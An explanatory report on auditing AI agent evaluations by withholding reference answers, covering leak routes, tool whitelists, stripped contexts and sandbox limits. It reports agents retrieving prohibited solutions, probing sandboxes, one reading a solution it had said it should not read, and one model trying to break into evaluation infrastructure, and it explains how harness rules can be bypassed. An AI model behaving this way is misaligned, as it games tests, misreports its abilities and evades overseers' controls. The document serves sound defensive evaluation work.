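# Withholding reference answers from AI agents during evaluation

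## What withholding the answer can and cannot show

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps by calling tools, for example to open files, run commands or search the web. Evaluators mostly test agents on tasks with known answers because these are easier to grade, but the agent can sometimes get at the answer too. Some evaluators therefore rerun the agent on the same task with the answer out of reach. They limit it to a tool whitelist, a list of the only tools, commands or files it may use, and start it with a stripped context, a fresh session without notes or earlier conversation. The practice has no settled name, and descriptions of it are spread across benchmark audits, leak checks and studies of agent memory. Such a rerun can show whether the agent needed the answer to pass, but finding out whether it could solve other tasks takes a separate test.

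### A pass with the answer in the folder

Suppose an operator, the person or team that sets up and runs an agent, asks it to fix a rounding bug in a billing program. The folder that holds the program also holds the operator's own fix and a summary of the agent's attempt last week. The agent submits a fix that passes every test. The tests show that the fix works, but not how the agent arrived at it.

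The operator's fix is a reference solution. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends writing one for each task, because a working answer that passes the tests proves that the task is solvable and that the grading works. The summary is part of the agent's notes, which are text that the operator or the agent saves from earlier work and feeds back in later. Agents need notes because long jobs take more than one session. In one of Anthropic's experiments with long coding jobs, one agent broke a product specification into a list of tasks and another built the features one at a time, leaving written material for the next session.

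A model's context is all the input it has at a given step, from the instructions to the results of earlier tool calls. The harness is the software around the model. It supplies the prompt, the tools and the notes, carries out the tool calls and sets the limits. Anthropic notes that a test of an agent always tests the model and harness together. The transcript is the record of messages, tool calls and results from one run.

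Real benchmarks contain folders like this. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026), a set of command-line tasks built to catch agents taking shortcuts, deliberately places a directory of reference solutions and test files within the agent's reach, with a readme file that marks it as off limits. On one task, the model Kimi K3 found the solution script, wrote "JACKPOT!" in its reasoning, and planned to run the script for the correct output before re-deriving the data layout. Other such folders arise by accident. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a task from the software project Ansible in which the agent could read the fixed code and the hidden tests.

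### Four ways to a correct answer

The agent in the billing case may have read the operator's fix or followed last week's summary. If the billing program is public code, the agent may have recalled the fix from training. It may also have worked out the fix from the bug report and the program.

An agent can find a reference answer outside its working folder. In 2025 CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched its own evaluation transcripts for what it calls solution contamination, in which an agent solves a task with information that the evaluator never meant it to have. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs from public software projects, OpenAI's model o3 had downloaded the current version of the function it was supposed to repair. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises that require finding a secret string, GPT-5 fetched a walkthrough from the web,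 searched it for the string's usual format and submitted the match. CAISI found only a handful of such successes. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports far more copying. In a benchmark of 731 longer programming tasks, a frontier model took reference solutions word for word from the code-hosting site GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved.

Following a summary is harder to spot, since operators give agents notes so that they will use them. Last week's notes might describe a method, such as checking the order of operations because the program rounds before it adds tax. They might also give the answer, such as changing line 212 so that the rounding comes last. *MemDev-Bench* (2026), a test of memory systems for coding agents, took 76 tasks that an agent without memory had solved in all three of its runs, and traced the failures that appeared once the agent had memory. Agents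 tended to adopt the remembered solution without reassessing it, and often applied it to the wrong component even after they had found the right files. The evidence covers only failures, but the same habit would produce a pass whenever the old solution happened to fit.

However, the presence of a note or a solution does little to show that the agent used it. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent may overlook or misread a record in its context. Shao and colleagues similarly don't reject a run just because a solution file was within reach, since the agent may have made no use of it.

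A model can recall an answer without finding it in a file or a note. Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and the model can memorize whole passages of public code in the process. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for at least some of the benchmark's tasks. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash returned parts of the task text and the fix verbatim, including line numbers. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) suggests that this is common. The models in its tests started with the identifier and a few fragments of the bug report, and had no access to the code. Each model showed clear signs of leakage on more than 65% of the tasks, and could recall concrete content of the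 fix or the tests on more than 18%.

An agent can also combine these ways. The tests for one SWE-bench Verified task required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem statement did not explicitly require. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 recalled from release notes roughly when the parameter was added to the software, and took it into account while solving the task. The parameter came from training, but the rest of the solution may have been ordinary programming. Kimi K3's plan to run the reference solution and then re-derive the layout combined reading the answer with working it out.

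### What the whitelist and the stripped context remove

A whitelist restricts only tool calls. In the billing case, the operator could let the agent read the program's source files and run its tests, and have the harness refuse everything else. The agent then couldn't reach the worked fix or the web, or the summary if reading it required opening a file. But many harnesses paste notes into the prompt when the session starts. The whitelist can't block these notes because no tool call takes place, so the operator also has to strip them from the context. Both measures are needed, since stripping the context alone would leave the worked fix in the folder.

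| How the agent got the answer | Effect of a tool whitelist | Effect of a stripped context |
|---|---|---|
| Read the reference solution | Stops it, if the list leaves no other route open | Stops it only where the prompt or notes contained the solution |
| Followed a prior summary | Stops it where the agent must open a file to see the summary | Stops it where the harness loads the summary at the start |
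| Recalled the answer from training | None | None |
| Worked the answer out | None, unless the work needs a tool that is not on the list | None, unless the notes held facts that the task requires |

Neither measure prevents a model from recalling answers from its training data, because what it memorised is stored in its weights. An operator can remove an agent's files, tools and notes and still test it, but the agent cannot run without the weights. Dan and colleagues use a strict network lock that lets the agent's machine reach only the model, yet they still list memorisation among their limitations because the public fixes are older than the models they evaluate.

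Evaluators often guard against recall by choosing tasks that appeared after the model's training cutoff, the date at which its training text ends. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) observes that this does not stop the agent from reading a solution during the run, for instance in the text of the bug report. Evaluators therefore still need to block access to the answer, which in turn does not prevent recall. *VEX-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can judge if a software vulnerability is exploitable, addresses the two problems separately. Its builders blocked the agent's access to the answers and deleted the version history. They then checked whether the models had memorised the source material, and found no meaningful evidence that they had.

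### Memorisation and transfer

People who discuss blocked runs often use the words "memorised" and "learned", and both need care. *Towards the Generalizability of Leveraging ChatGPT in APR via Self-enhancing* (2026) gives the common definition of memorisation as a language model's ability to recall and reproduce its training data. By this definition, an agent does not memorise a file by copying it from its folder.

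Transfer means solving a new task with a method learned on a different one. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* separates three cases of rising difficulty: repeating the same episode or a near-duplicate, solving an unseen variant from the same family, and applying shared structure to a distinct task. For the billing agent, the same bug again would be a repeat, a rounding error in the program's refund module would be a variant, and a payroll program that deducts contributions in the wrong order would be a distinct task with shared structure. A blocked run tests only the first case, because it reruns the same task by design.

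For that reason, passing a task with the answer blocked does not show transfer. When Dan and colleagues blocked GitHub, the model still passed 237 of the 351 tasks on which it had copied a solution. It therefore did not need the copied solution on about two thirds of these tasks, and it would have been wrong to treat the copying as proof that it could not solve them. But the model may have recalled some of the 237 fixes from training. Even if it worked out every one, the result does not test whether anything learned on one task would help with another.

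Agents may also find the reference answer despite attempts to withhold it. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes an audit of coding environments in which the auditors had scrubbed the version history so that agents could not find the fix there. In 24 of 66 sessions, the agent fetched the repository or the fix from GitHub instead. A pass in one of those sessions would wrongly look like a pass without access to the fix.

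If an agent passes a task but fails once access is blocked, it more likely depended on something the block removed than on a memorised answer. Blocking access doesn't change the agent's weights, so an agent that had memorised the fix should, if anything, still pass. What it lost need not have been the answer. When CAISI reviewed how its agents used the internet, the most common use was installing software packages. Agents on security tasks also consulted documentation and a public database of factored numbers. A whitelist that cuts off such help makes the task harder than the one the agent passed before.

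A pass can also turn into a failure by chance. An agent that solves a task in half of its attempts will fail about half of the reruns that follow a pass, even if the block changed nothing. Large numbers of results can show whether chance explains the changes across a whole benchmark. Dan and colleagues cite SWE-Bench Pro Verified, a separate repair of the same benchmark, in which blocking the leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and 15 of its failures into passes. Chance alone would have moved about as many results in each direction, so the change in conditions lowered this model's score, though chance could still explain any single one of the 186 failures.

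### Why the question matters, and more so for agents

A test score matters because of what it suggests about work outside the test, where the agent has no worked solution to read. Shao and colleagues use the term "protocol validity" for the condition that earning the score must require the ability the test is meant to measure. If the agent can pass by reading the answer, the score is no longer good evidence of that ability, whether or not anyone forbade reading it. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, likewise judges a solution by the evaluator's intent. It adds that loopholes unfairly penalise models that stay closer to the intent of the instructions. It also reports that performance fell by about 15% when the company Scale AI blocked its models from Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks.

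Even a model without tools may have seen the answers to a fixed list of questions in training, and *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) warns that evaluations which fail to separate memorisation from generalisation risk overstating what a system can safely do. Such a model can draw only on the question and its weights, but an agent can also search, read files, write and run its own code, and keep notes from one attempt to the next. Dan and colleagues found that, with network access, Claude Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in 32 of 642 runs and in 25 of those downloaded the repository the task came from. Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage on some internal tests by examining the version history left by previous attempts.

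Certifying that an agent had no access to the answers is also difficult. In *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) checked nine configurations of a public leaderboard for three routes of access: exposure in training, retrieval during the run, and leakage through the harness. On the evidence available, they could not rule out access in any of the 27 assessments. They confirmed leaks in only four configurations, so most of the 27 remain unresolved, and an evaluator who wants to make a claim about capability still has to resolve them.

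An audit follows roughly this order. The auditor looks for every route by which the answer can reach the agent, closes those routes with a whitelist and a stripped context, and then runs the same tasks several times with access to the answer and several times without. To check for recall from training, the auditor also does a closed-book run, which removes the materials needed to work out the answer. If the agent had notes, the auditor checks whether they contain a method or the answer itself, and tries them on new tasks. Before announcing a verdict, the auditor also has to consider whether blocking access could have produced the result by itself.

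## Finding every route by which the answer can reach the agent

An auditor should list the leak routes before closing any of them, because several routes often lead to the same answer. Suppose the billing program is a public Python package whose maintainers have since fixed the rounding bug. If the auditor cuts off web access, the agent may still find the fix in the program's version history or in a newer copy of the package installed on the test machine.

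Evaluators who don't list the routes in advance may learn of one only after it has spoiled their runs. *EA-Graph* (Hsu, Chi and Everett, 2026) tested whether better notes help a coding agent notice which of its earlier checks no longer hold. In each session, the agent received a program it maintained and an update to the code that program was based on. It had to say, for each of 96 behaviours, whether the update affected it. In 19 of 24 sessions in an early round, the agent compared the update with the previous version, which the designers had left in the version history. Agents with good notes then scored about the same as agents with none, so the round could not show whether better notes helped. The researchers then took the reference code out of version control and overwrote its files in place, so that only the agent's own program had a history.

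### What counts as a leak

Much of the information that helps an agent is legitimate. To decide what counts as solution contamination, CAISI also considers what would be available in the real setting a test imitates. A programmer fixing a new bug can read the documentation and the project's history, but can't look up a fix that hasn't been written yet.

An agent can reach a leaked answer through ordinary work. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes an agent that had to repair bluemonday, a package that strips dangerous code from web pages. The bug description suggested that an earlier change had caused the bug, and the project's full history was in the folder. Before editing anything, the agent decided to look there for the original fix. The paper argues that a developer would do the same, and that the fault lies with a benchmark that includes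 the history with the bug. The auditor therefore starts by checking what the environment contains, whether or not the agent did anything that looks suspicious.

### How often agents retrieve the answer

*AuraForge* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents retrieve a prohibited answer when several routes to it are open. It used SusVibes, a benchmark in which the agent must rewrite a feature that the builders have removed from a real Python project. The agent had access to the version history and the network, but the prompt explicitly prohibited retrieving the reference implementation, which is the project's own code for the missing feature. Agents retrieved it in 16% of 5,174 runs across 26 combinations of agent and model, and the rate reached 40% for one model. A route therefore belongs on the list even if the prompt prohibits using it.

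The retrievals came through four channels. Most went through the version history, where agents opened a revision from before the builders removed the feature. Agents also read copies already on the disk, fetched the file from a code-hosting site, or installed the fixed version of the package and read its source. For their own set of training tasks, Wang and colleagues closed the history channel by shipping each project as a single commit. They deleted the copies on the disk and used a filter for the other two channels, which refuses commands such as `git clone` and `pip download` while the agent is working.

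A run counted as a retrieval if the agent viewed the reference implementation, or content directly derived from it, by any route. Reading the current files, installing the declared dependencies and reading the functional tests did not count. A set of rules scanned every tool call and flagged any read of another revision, any fetch from a code host, any installation of a specific package version and any read inside an installed package. The rules were deliberately broad and flagged about a quarter of the runs. A language model then read each flagged transcript, decided whether the agent had obtained the reference, and cited the relevant steps.

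Compared with the final 16%, this means the model cleared roughly a third of the flagged runs. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) takes a blunter approach and forbids the commands `git log` and `git show`, which list and display past changes. Where the evaluators can't disable these commands, they search the transcripts afterwards and mark any pass that used one as a failure. This takes less work, but it also fails an agent that only glanced at the titles of old changes, which Wang and colleagues treat as harmless. Both methods examine only the runs that match a rule, so they can miss an agent that uses a route nobody wrote a rule for.

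CAISI found far lower rates. Hamin and Edelman, who wrote up its search, report that solution contamination produced a pass in at least 0.3% of transcripts on Cybench and 0.1% on SWE-bench Verified. These figures count only passes that resulted from contamination, while Wang and colleagues counted every run in which the agent saw the reference, whether or not it passed. The benchmarks and models also differed, so the gap between 0.1% and 16% can't be read as a trend.

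### Version history

Most software projects track their versions with Git, which stores each saved change as a commit. A copy of the project made today contains every commit up to today. Even if the evaluator resets the working files to the day before the fix, the fix is still in the history.

Removing the answer from an agent's environment is easy to get wrong. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) found that its containers, the sealed environments in which agents work, still held the reference fixes for projects in languages other than Python. The setup code had removed the link to the online repository but left the local history intact, so an agent could use a pull request number from the task description to find the commit with the fix. The paper then compared eight models on 300 tasks before and after deleting the later commits. None scored higher after the cleanup. Opus 4.7 fell by 8.0 percentage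 points, Kimi 2.6 by 5.0 and Qwen 3.6-flash by 2.0. Qwen's drop amounts to six tasks, which could easily be chance.

Git can also keep a commit after every branch and tag that led to it is gone, and an agent that has the commit's identifier can still open it. *Code Isn't Memory* (2026), a study of a code index for agents, dealt with this by making Git physically delete the fix and everything after it. A script then checked for later commits and aborted the run if it found any, which stopped 12 runs before the agent started. The researchers had also removed links to the original bug report from the task text.

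Even so, a later search of 386 transcripts found five runs in which the agent had opened an older commit that touched a file the fix changes. These commits came before the task's starting point, so deleting the later ones could not remove them. The researchers excluded all five runs, whatever their result, which changed each reported measure by less than one percentage point.

Wang and colleagues ran into the same difficulty. A feature usually develops over many commits by different developers, and in the team's preliminary experiments agents kept exploiting the remaining history after the commits containing the reference were hidden. The team therefore deletes the whole history. *DeNovoSWE* (2026), in which agents write an entire project from its documentation, does the same so that agents cannot recover the old code from Git's internal logs and stray objects. Deleting the history makes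 the task somewhat less realistic, since a developer could normally consult it. When an earlier change introduced a bug, the history may be the quickest legitimate way to find the cause.

### Copies of the fix on the machine

Deleting the history does not remove copies of the code elsewhere on the disk. Evaluators often distribute a task as an image, a snapshot of a machine with the operating system, packages and project already in place. According to Wang and colleagues, the fixed code tends to survive in an image because the builders first set up the project in its *fixed* state, so that the dependencies install properly and the build succeeds. The builders then roll back the working files and cut out the feature, but whatever the build produced from the fixed code stays behind, including the installed package, the compiled files and the archive in the package manager's cache. Some agents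 found a copy of the package in their own harness's Python environment.

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) lists what to remove: compiled outputs, Java archives, installed Python modules and their compiled bytecode, package caches, hidden tests, the reference patch and revealing comments in the code. A file deleted in one layer of an image may survive in an earlier layer, so the benchmark's builders flatten the image into a single layer. They sweep it twice because checking that the task works creates new files.

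A list like this covers only the places somebody thought of. Wang and colleagues instead regenerate the fixed version of each file they cut code from and compare it with every file in the image. After deleting the copies they find, they check that the security tests still fail on the vulnerable code and pass on the fixed code, and that the functional tests give the same results as before. If a deletion changes any of these results, they undo it. If the image then still exposes the fix, they drop the task.

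The package installer pip includes its own copy of `requests`, a popular library for fetching web pages, so a fix to `requests` is present on any machine that has pip. Wang and colleagues normally leave a copy alone when it belongs to another package, because it is part of the environment. But here the only remedy is to remove pip, which they consider acceptable if the tests can run without it.

### File dates, stale files and other runs

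Some leaks only narrow down where the answer is. A test file named `test_round_after_tax.py` would reveal the cause of the billing bug without containing any of the fix. In the EA-Graph study, the file dates were the clue. The update rewrote only the files it changed, so a directory listing showed which files those were, and the agent in one session used this. Hsu and colleagues tried giving every file the same recent date, but the agent in another session inferred that the update had rewritten everything. They settled on giving every file the oldest date in the folder.

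The researchers left one route open and discovered it late in the study. Old bytecode in the reference folder allowed an agent to reconstruct an earlier version of the code. That version predated the one against which the researchers had verified the agent's program, so a comparison with it also flagged changes from a previous update. In two sessions, the agent relied on the bytecode and scored 0.694 and 0.718, where 1 is a perfect score. In two others, the agent found the bytecode, rejected it as evidence from an unrelated state, and scored 1.000 and 0.970. An auditor who investigated only surprisingly high scores would have missed this leak.

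Other runs can also leave material behind. Some EA-Graph sessions ran at the same time and shared a scratch directory. Agents in three of them reported seeing scripts or file comparisons from other sessions there. They said they had ignored this material, and the directory did not contain the correct answers. But if an agent attempts a task several times, a shared directory could pass a working solution from one attempt to the next, as saved notes can. The researchers also excluded one generated test project because its template contained files from an earlier process.

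### The web and the package registries

CAISI originally gave its agents internet access on SWE-bench Verified so that they could install the packages a task needed. One agent, o3, also used the package installer to download the latest version of the library it was supposed to repair, and then read the source. Blocking GitHub would not have prevented this. CAISI reports in *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* that it is moving its coding tests fully offline. For its hacking tests, where agents have more legitimate uses for the web, it allows package installation and access to a list of approved sites. It also found that its old Cybench prompt had no instruction against looking up walkthroughs.

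Whether an open package registry leaks the answer depends on the task. In *VulnBump* (2026), agents replace a project's vulnerable dependencies while keeping its build and tests working, so they need to download newer packages. *VulnBump* therefore leaves the package registries reachable but blocks GitHub and three services that serve copies of its files. Two of the projects are exempt from this block because they fetch something from GitHub during setup. For those two, only rules on the agent's web tool restrict access to GitHub, and the agent can still reach it from the command line.

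An agent that answers questions by searching the web may retrieve a page that has the test question, or a near-duplicate, next to its answer. Scale Labs calls this search-time contamination. It found that the sites its agents had retrieved included Hugging Face.

The list of routes should also include the evaluator's own systems. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a report by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes probing the evaluation software for a leaked solution as a common form of cheating in the institute's hacking tests. In one task that a configuration error had made impossible to solve, the model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure. The attempt failed, but AISI says it could have succeeded against a less secure system. Auditors can't rely on asking the agent which routes it took, because the models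 in these tests did not consistently admit to attempted cheating.

### Answers that the harness supplies

Sometimes the operator gives the agent the answer. On a public leaderboard the operator is often a company entering its own product, and it controls the agent's program, prompt and setup files. Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update* describes several such cases on its set of command-line tasks. OpenBlock had stored encrypted solutions inside its agent's program. QuantFlow's agent uploaded each task's folder of tests during setup, which the company said was an accident. ForgeCode's agent began each task by writing an instruction file for itself, and in multiple instances it downloaded the solution and put it in that file.

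Terminal-Bench scores an attempt zero if the model exploits a loophole, such as by finding a solution online, but removes the whole submission if the submitter gave the agent task-specific information. Neither rule clearly covers ForgeCode's case, because the agent fetched the solutions itself, but in a setup step that was part of the product. The Terminal-Bench team listed it among the cases of cheating and set the affected attempts to zero.

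Checks designed for the other routes can miss an answer that comes with the harness. If the solution is already in the prompt, a scan of the tool calls won't show the agent fetching it. If the agent's program decrypts the solution during the run, searching the disk for the text of the fix won't find it either. The auditor has to read the complete prompt the model receives, including the text the harness adds, and inspect everything the harness uploads. Terminal-Bench now requires a full transcript for every passing attempt and uses an AI judge to review them. Evaluators also sometimes give agents the answers by mistake. CAISI learned that its agents had found the secret string for one Cybench task in a configuration file accessible from the environment.

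### An inventory for one repository task

For the billing task, the auditor can pick a distinctive line from the maintainers' fix, such as the new rounding expression. The auditor should search for it inside the agent's container and with the agent's permissions, so that the search covers what the agent can reach. A plain text search misses compressed archives and bytecode, so the auditor unpacks any archives first and looks for compiled copies of the billing module by file name.

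| Route | How to test for it | How to close it |
|---|---|---|
| Task text | Look for web links, pull request numbers and commit identifiers in the bug report | Delete them, and check that the report still makes sense |
| Task files | Search the folder, including comments and configuration files, for the line from the fix and for hidden tests | Move these files off the agent's machine |
| Version history | List every commit and stray object, and search them all for the line | Delete the history and create a new one with a single commit |
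| Installed and compiled copies | Compare the fixed file with every file on the disk, including the harness's own packages | Delete the copies and empty the package caches |
| Earlier image layers | Unpack each layer and search it for deleted files | Flatten the image into one layer |
| File names and dates | Sort the files by date and see if the faulty one stands out; read the names of the test files | Set all dates to the oldest one; rename revealing files |
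| The web | Try to fetch the fix from the code host, from a mirror and through a search engine | Cut the network connection, or allow only approved sites |
| Package registry | Try to install the version that contains the fix | Install the dependencies beforehand and block further downloads |
| Evaluation software | Try to reach the grader and its files from the agent's account | Keep the grader and the reference solution on a separate machine |
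| The harness | Read the full prompt and all uploaded files; inspect the agent's program | Remove the material, or run the task in a harness that the auditor controls |
| Notes and shared folders | Search saved notes and scratch directories for text from earlier attempts | Start every run with empty directories and no notes |

After each deletion, the auditor runs the tests on the faulty program with and without the maintainers' fix. Unless the tests still fail without the fix and pass with it, the deletion has damaged the task. The auditor may also be unable to delete an older commit that reveals the answer, because a task that asks the agent to find which past change introduced the bug requires the history. In that case the auditor can leave the commit in place, search the transcripts for its use and exclude the runs in which the agent used it.

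A few trial runs will probably reveal routes that are missing from the table. CAISI recommends starting with an AI reviewer that flags too much, such as every internet search, and having people check what it flags. CAISI's AI reviewers became more reliable once they had the intended solution to each task, and could then be set to flag any pass that reached the answer in a different way.

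## Limiting the tools and stripping the context

After listing the routes to the answer, the auditor has to decide how firmly to close each one. The weakest measure is an instruction in the prompt not to look at the answer, which the agent can ignore. A rule in the harness is stronger because it blocks certain tool calls. A boundary in the operating system is stronger still because it also covers programs that the agent starts or writes. In the billing case, the auditor could tell the agent not to open the maintainers' fix, set the harness to block calls that open that file, or run the agent under an account that can't see it.

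Anthropic distinguishes instructions from rules in the documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code. Instructions in the prompt shape what the model tries to do, but they don't change what the program around it allows.

### An instruction not to look

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) measured how well an instruction alone keeps agents from cheating. It gave 22 models from seven providers the same 23 medium-difficulty tasks from Cybench, a set of hacking exercises in which the agent has to find a secret string. The tasks come from public contests, and people have posted solutions to many of them online. Every model ran in the same harness, with a shell, Python, file tools and web tools, for at most 30 minutes or 1,000 steps.

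Each model attempted each task once under each of three prompts. The baseline prompt did not mention cheating. The standard prompt told the agent to solve the task legitimately, without searching the internet for the solution or reading the string from configuration files or the task's infrastructure. The severe prompt listed the prohibited actions and warned that the evaluation was monitored and that any of these actions would mean automatic failure. This produced 1,518 transcripts. The researchers dropped the 23 from Grok 4.20 under the standard prompt, because in 18 of them the model had stopped within six messages, and analysed the remaining 1,495.

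They checked every transcript in four stages. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model, read the whole transcript and judged each tool call. Because this judge tended to overlook cheating in transcripts of more than 100 messages, a pattern-matching program then searched for signs of cheating it had missed, such as the name of a contest in a web search. Where the program and the judge disagreed, the judge reviewed the action again in context. A person settled the remaining disagreements and spot-checked the less certain verdicts. Context matters because reading the file containing the secret string is often the correct solution on the machine under attack, but it is cheating in the agent's own sandbox, the closed environment where it works.

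| | Baseline | Standard | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs analysed | 506 | 483 | 506 |
| Runs with an attempt to cheat | 33.0% | 18.6% | 8.5% |
| Passes | 210 | 204 | 185 |
| Passes that involved cheating | 78 | 30 | 11 |
| Runs solved without cheating | 26.1% | 36.0% | 34.4% |
| Runs with a web search for the answer | 161 | 76 | 25 |
| Runs that probed the sandbox for the answer | 15 | 29 | 20 |

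Failed attempts counted as cheating, so a model cheated if it searched for a published solution, even if it found nothing. By this measure, 21 of the 22 models cheated at least once under the baseline prompt. The instructions helped, but eight models still had at least one cheated pass under the severe prompt. In one of these runs, Qwen 3.6 Plus found a published solution and wrote that it should not read it. About 80 messages later, after failing to solve the task by itself, it read the solution.

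The share of clean solves rose, which suggests that some models could solve tasks on which they had been cheating. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 tasks under the baseline prompt, 11 of them with cheating. Under the standard prompt it passed 20, all cleanly, so its eight clean baseline passes were a poor estimate of what it could do. On five of the 23 tasks, however, every baseline pass involved cheating. Under the severe prompt, models produced nine clean solves across two of these tasks, but no model solved the other three cleanly. Most models probably needed the published solution for those three.

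A clean solve means only that the audit found no cheating in the transcript. A solve would also count as clean if the model recalled a published solution from training.

Each model ran each task only once per prompt, so small differences between prompts mean little. To estimate the noise, Kouremetis and colleagues looked at tasks on which a model had not cheated under either of two prompts. The result changed between pass and fail 18.9% of the time. They conclude that two runs of one model over the 23 tasks can differ by about four tasks by chance. In a blog post of the same title, Kouremetis (2026) says that the instructions made four models cheat more. The paper does not support this, because its tests could not distinguish such increases from noise. The totals are more reliable because each combines about 500 runs. The fall from 78 cheated passes to 11 is very unlikely to be due to chance.

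The instructions worked much better against web searches than against probing of the sandbox. Seven models that had not probed it under the baseline prompt did so under the severe one. The overall rise from 15 runs to 20 is small enough to be chance, but probing certainly didn't fall as web searches did. The severe prompt also named several of the files it prohibited, which might have helped some models find them, though the study didn't test this. The study also can't show whether the list of prohibited actions or the threat of failure did more to reduce cheating, because the severe prompt added both.

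How much instructions reduce cheating probably depends on the tasks. Kouremetis and colleagues cite an earlier study, ImpossibleBench, in which stricter instructions cut cheating on programming tasks from over 85% to as little as 1%. They recommend instructions as a free first layer, but say evaluators still need controls in the environment. For an audit, a run restricted only by an instruction is an open run, because the agent could reach the answer throughout.

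### A rule in the harness

A harness can use a blocklist instead of a whitelist, refusing the calls on the list and allowing all others. The two differ most when the auditor forgets an entry. An omission from a blocklist leaves a route to the answer open, and it goes undetected until someone notices an agent using it. If the omission is from a whitelist, the agent can't do some of its legitimate work, which usually causes an error in the first trial run. AuraForge's filter on commands such as `git clone` is a blocklist, which suits a team that wants to leave the agent's environment mostly intact, but an auditor who wants to say that the agent could not have reached the answer needs a whitelist.

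*PowerBench* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on questions about simulated records from a power grid. The agents have only five read-only tools, which list the records, search them, open a document, load a series of measurements and run Python. The Python tool cannot access files or the network, so the agents can use it only to calculate. None of the tools can open the correct answers. The harness also limits how much text each call returns and how many calls an agent can make.

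When an agent is limited to a narrow whitelist of tools, a low score may partly reflect trouble using them. In one of the three groups of questions, 81% of Qwen3.8-Max's tool calls ended in an error. Its searches found 91% of the sources it needed, but it read only 41% of the evidence.

An "allow list" in a product's settings may not block the calls it leaves out. In Claude Code, an allow rule lets a call run without asking the user first. If no rule covers a call, whether the harness refuses it depends on the permission mode. By default, a built-in set of commands for reading and searching files runs without approval in every mode. Anthropic explains that the harness checks deny rules before allow rules, and that a narrow allow rule can't make an exception to a broad deny rule. An operator therefore can't deny everything and then permit a few calls. To get a whitelist, the operator can use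 the permission mode `dontAsk`, which refuses calls that the operator has not approved in advance, although the built-in reading commands still run unless a deny rule covers them. The operator can also attach a small program that inspects every call before it runs.

Denying a whole tool also removes its description from the model's context. A rule against only some uses of a tool leaves the description in place and blocks the matching calls. Removing the tool is usually better for an audit, because the agent then wastes no steps trying to use it.

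A whitelist of tool names does little to restrict an agent if it includes a general shell. The list might contain only "read file", "edit file", "run tests" and "shell", but the shell can start any program on the machine, including programs the agent has just written. Anthropic warns, for instance, that limiting Claude Code's web tool to certain sites does not limit network access while the shell is available.

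The operator can add rules about the text of shell commands, but many different commands can do the same thing. Anthropic calls rules about a command's arguments "fragile" and says that a deny rule covers the form in which the model usually writes the command, but is not a security boundary around the program.

Gore (2026) tested rules of this kind in *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering*. In one harness, a small extension checked each shell command against a list of patterns and blocked commands that deleted files. It worked in the test, but it could block only commands sent through the harness's shell tool. Gore suggests judging a control by whether it covers every path to the behaviour it should prevent. Products also differ in how well they enforce such rules. When Gore prohibited file deletion through each product's own settings, the score on the tool tests rose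 from 50% to 100% in Claude Code but stayed at 50% in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

The auditor can avoid the problem by replacing the shell with tools made for the task. *AGIBenchmark* (2026), a test of general-purpose agents, gives them tools for actions such as reading a source file or running the public tests. No tool can open the scoring program, the reference solution or the hidden tests. Code written by the model runs in a separate, restricted process with limits on computing time. If the harness refuses a call, it returns a message explaining what was wrong with the call, while any other tool failure counts as a defect in the task. This distinction also helps an auditor, who could otherwise mistake a broken tool for a successful block.

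### A boundary in the operating system

Many programming tasks are unrealistic without a shell. The auditor can keep the shell if the operating system limits what it can reach. In Gore's set-up, the kernel, the core of the operating system, enforced these limits on every process the agent started, and nothing inside the sandbox could lift them until the session ended.

One of Gore's tests shows why a boundary is useful even when an agent isn't trying to evade anything. Gore asked an agent to install a malicious add-on in a harness that didn't support add-ons. The agent searched the computer, found a copy of Claude Code and installed the add-on there. Gore had not anticipated this, so a blocklist would probably have had no rule against it. A boundary that kept the agent within its own directories would have stopped it.

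The default settings of Claude Code's sandbox may not suit an audit, however. According to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, they let commands write only to the working directory but read almost the entire computer. This protects the user's files from damage but doesn't hide a reference solution. To hide it, the operator has to deny read access broadly and then allow it for the task's folder. The sandbox, unlike the permission rules, allows exceptions to a broad denial, so the operator can whitelist readable files.

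Two other defaults could let commands run outside the sandbox without stopping the run. If the sandbox can't start, perhaps because a component is missing, Claude Code shows a warning and runs the commands unsandboxed. If a command fails because of the sandbox, the model may ask to rerun it outside the sandbox, subject to the usual permissions. Anthropic provides a setting to turn off each behaviour, and an auditor should use both.

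The sandbox covers only shell commands and the programs they start. Claude Code's built-in tools for reading and editing files follow the permission rules instead. Guidance from the University of Vermont points out that these are two paths to the same files, and that a control on one doesn't automatically cover the other. If the auditor hides the maintainers' fix only from the shell, the agent can still open it with the file-reading tool.

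Network limits need similar care. Claude Code's sandbox sends traffic through a proxy, an intermediary program that checks the name of the requested site but not the encrypted content. If the operator approves a code host for one harmless file, the agent can also reach everything else on that site, including the fix. The harness may also need its own connections. Gore had to approve the address of a monitoring service to keep Claude Code connected to the model. With Codex, the network filter conflicted with the product's own proxy, and Gore could not get it to work. An auditor therefore can't assume that a boundary tested with one harness will start or hold with another.

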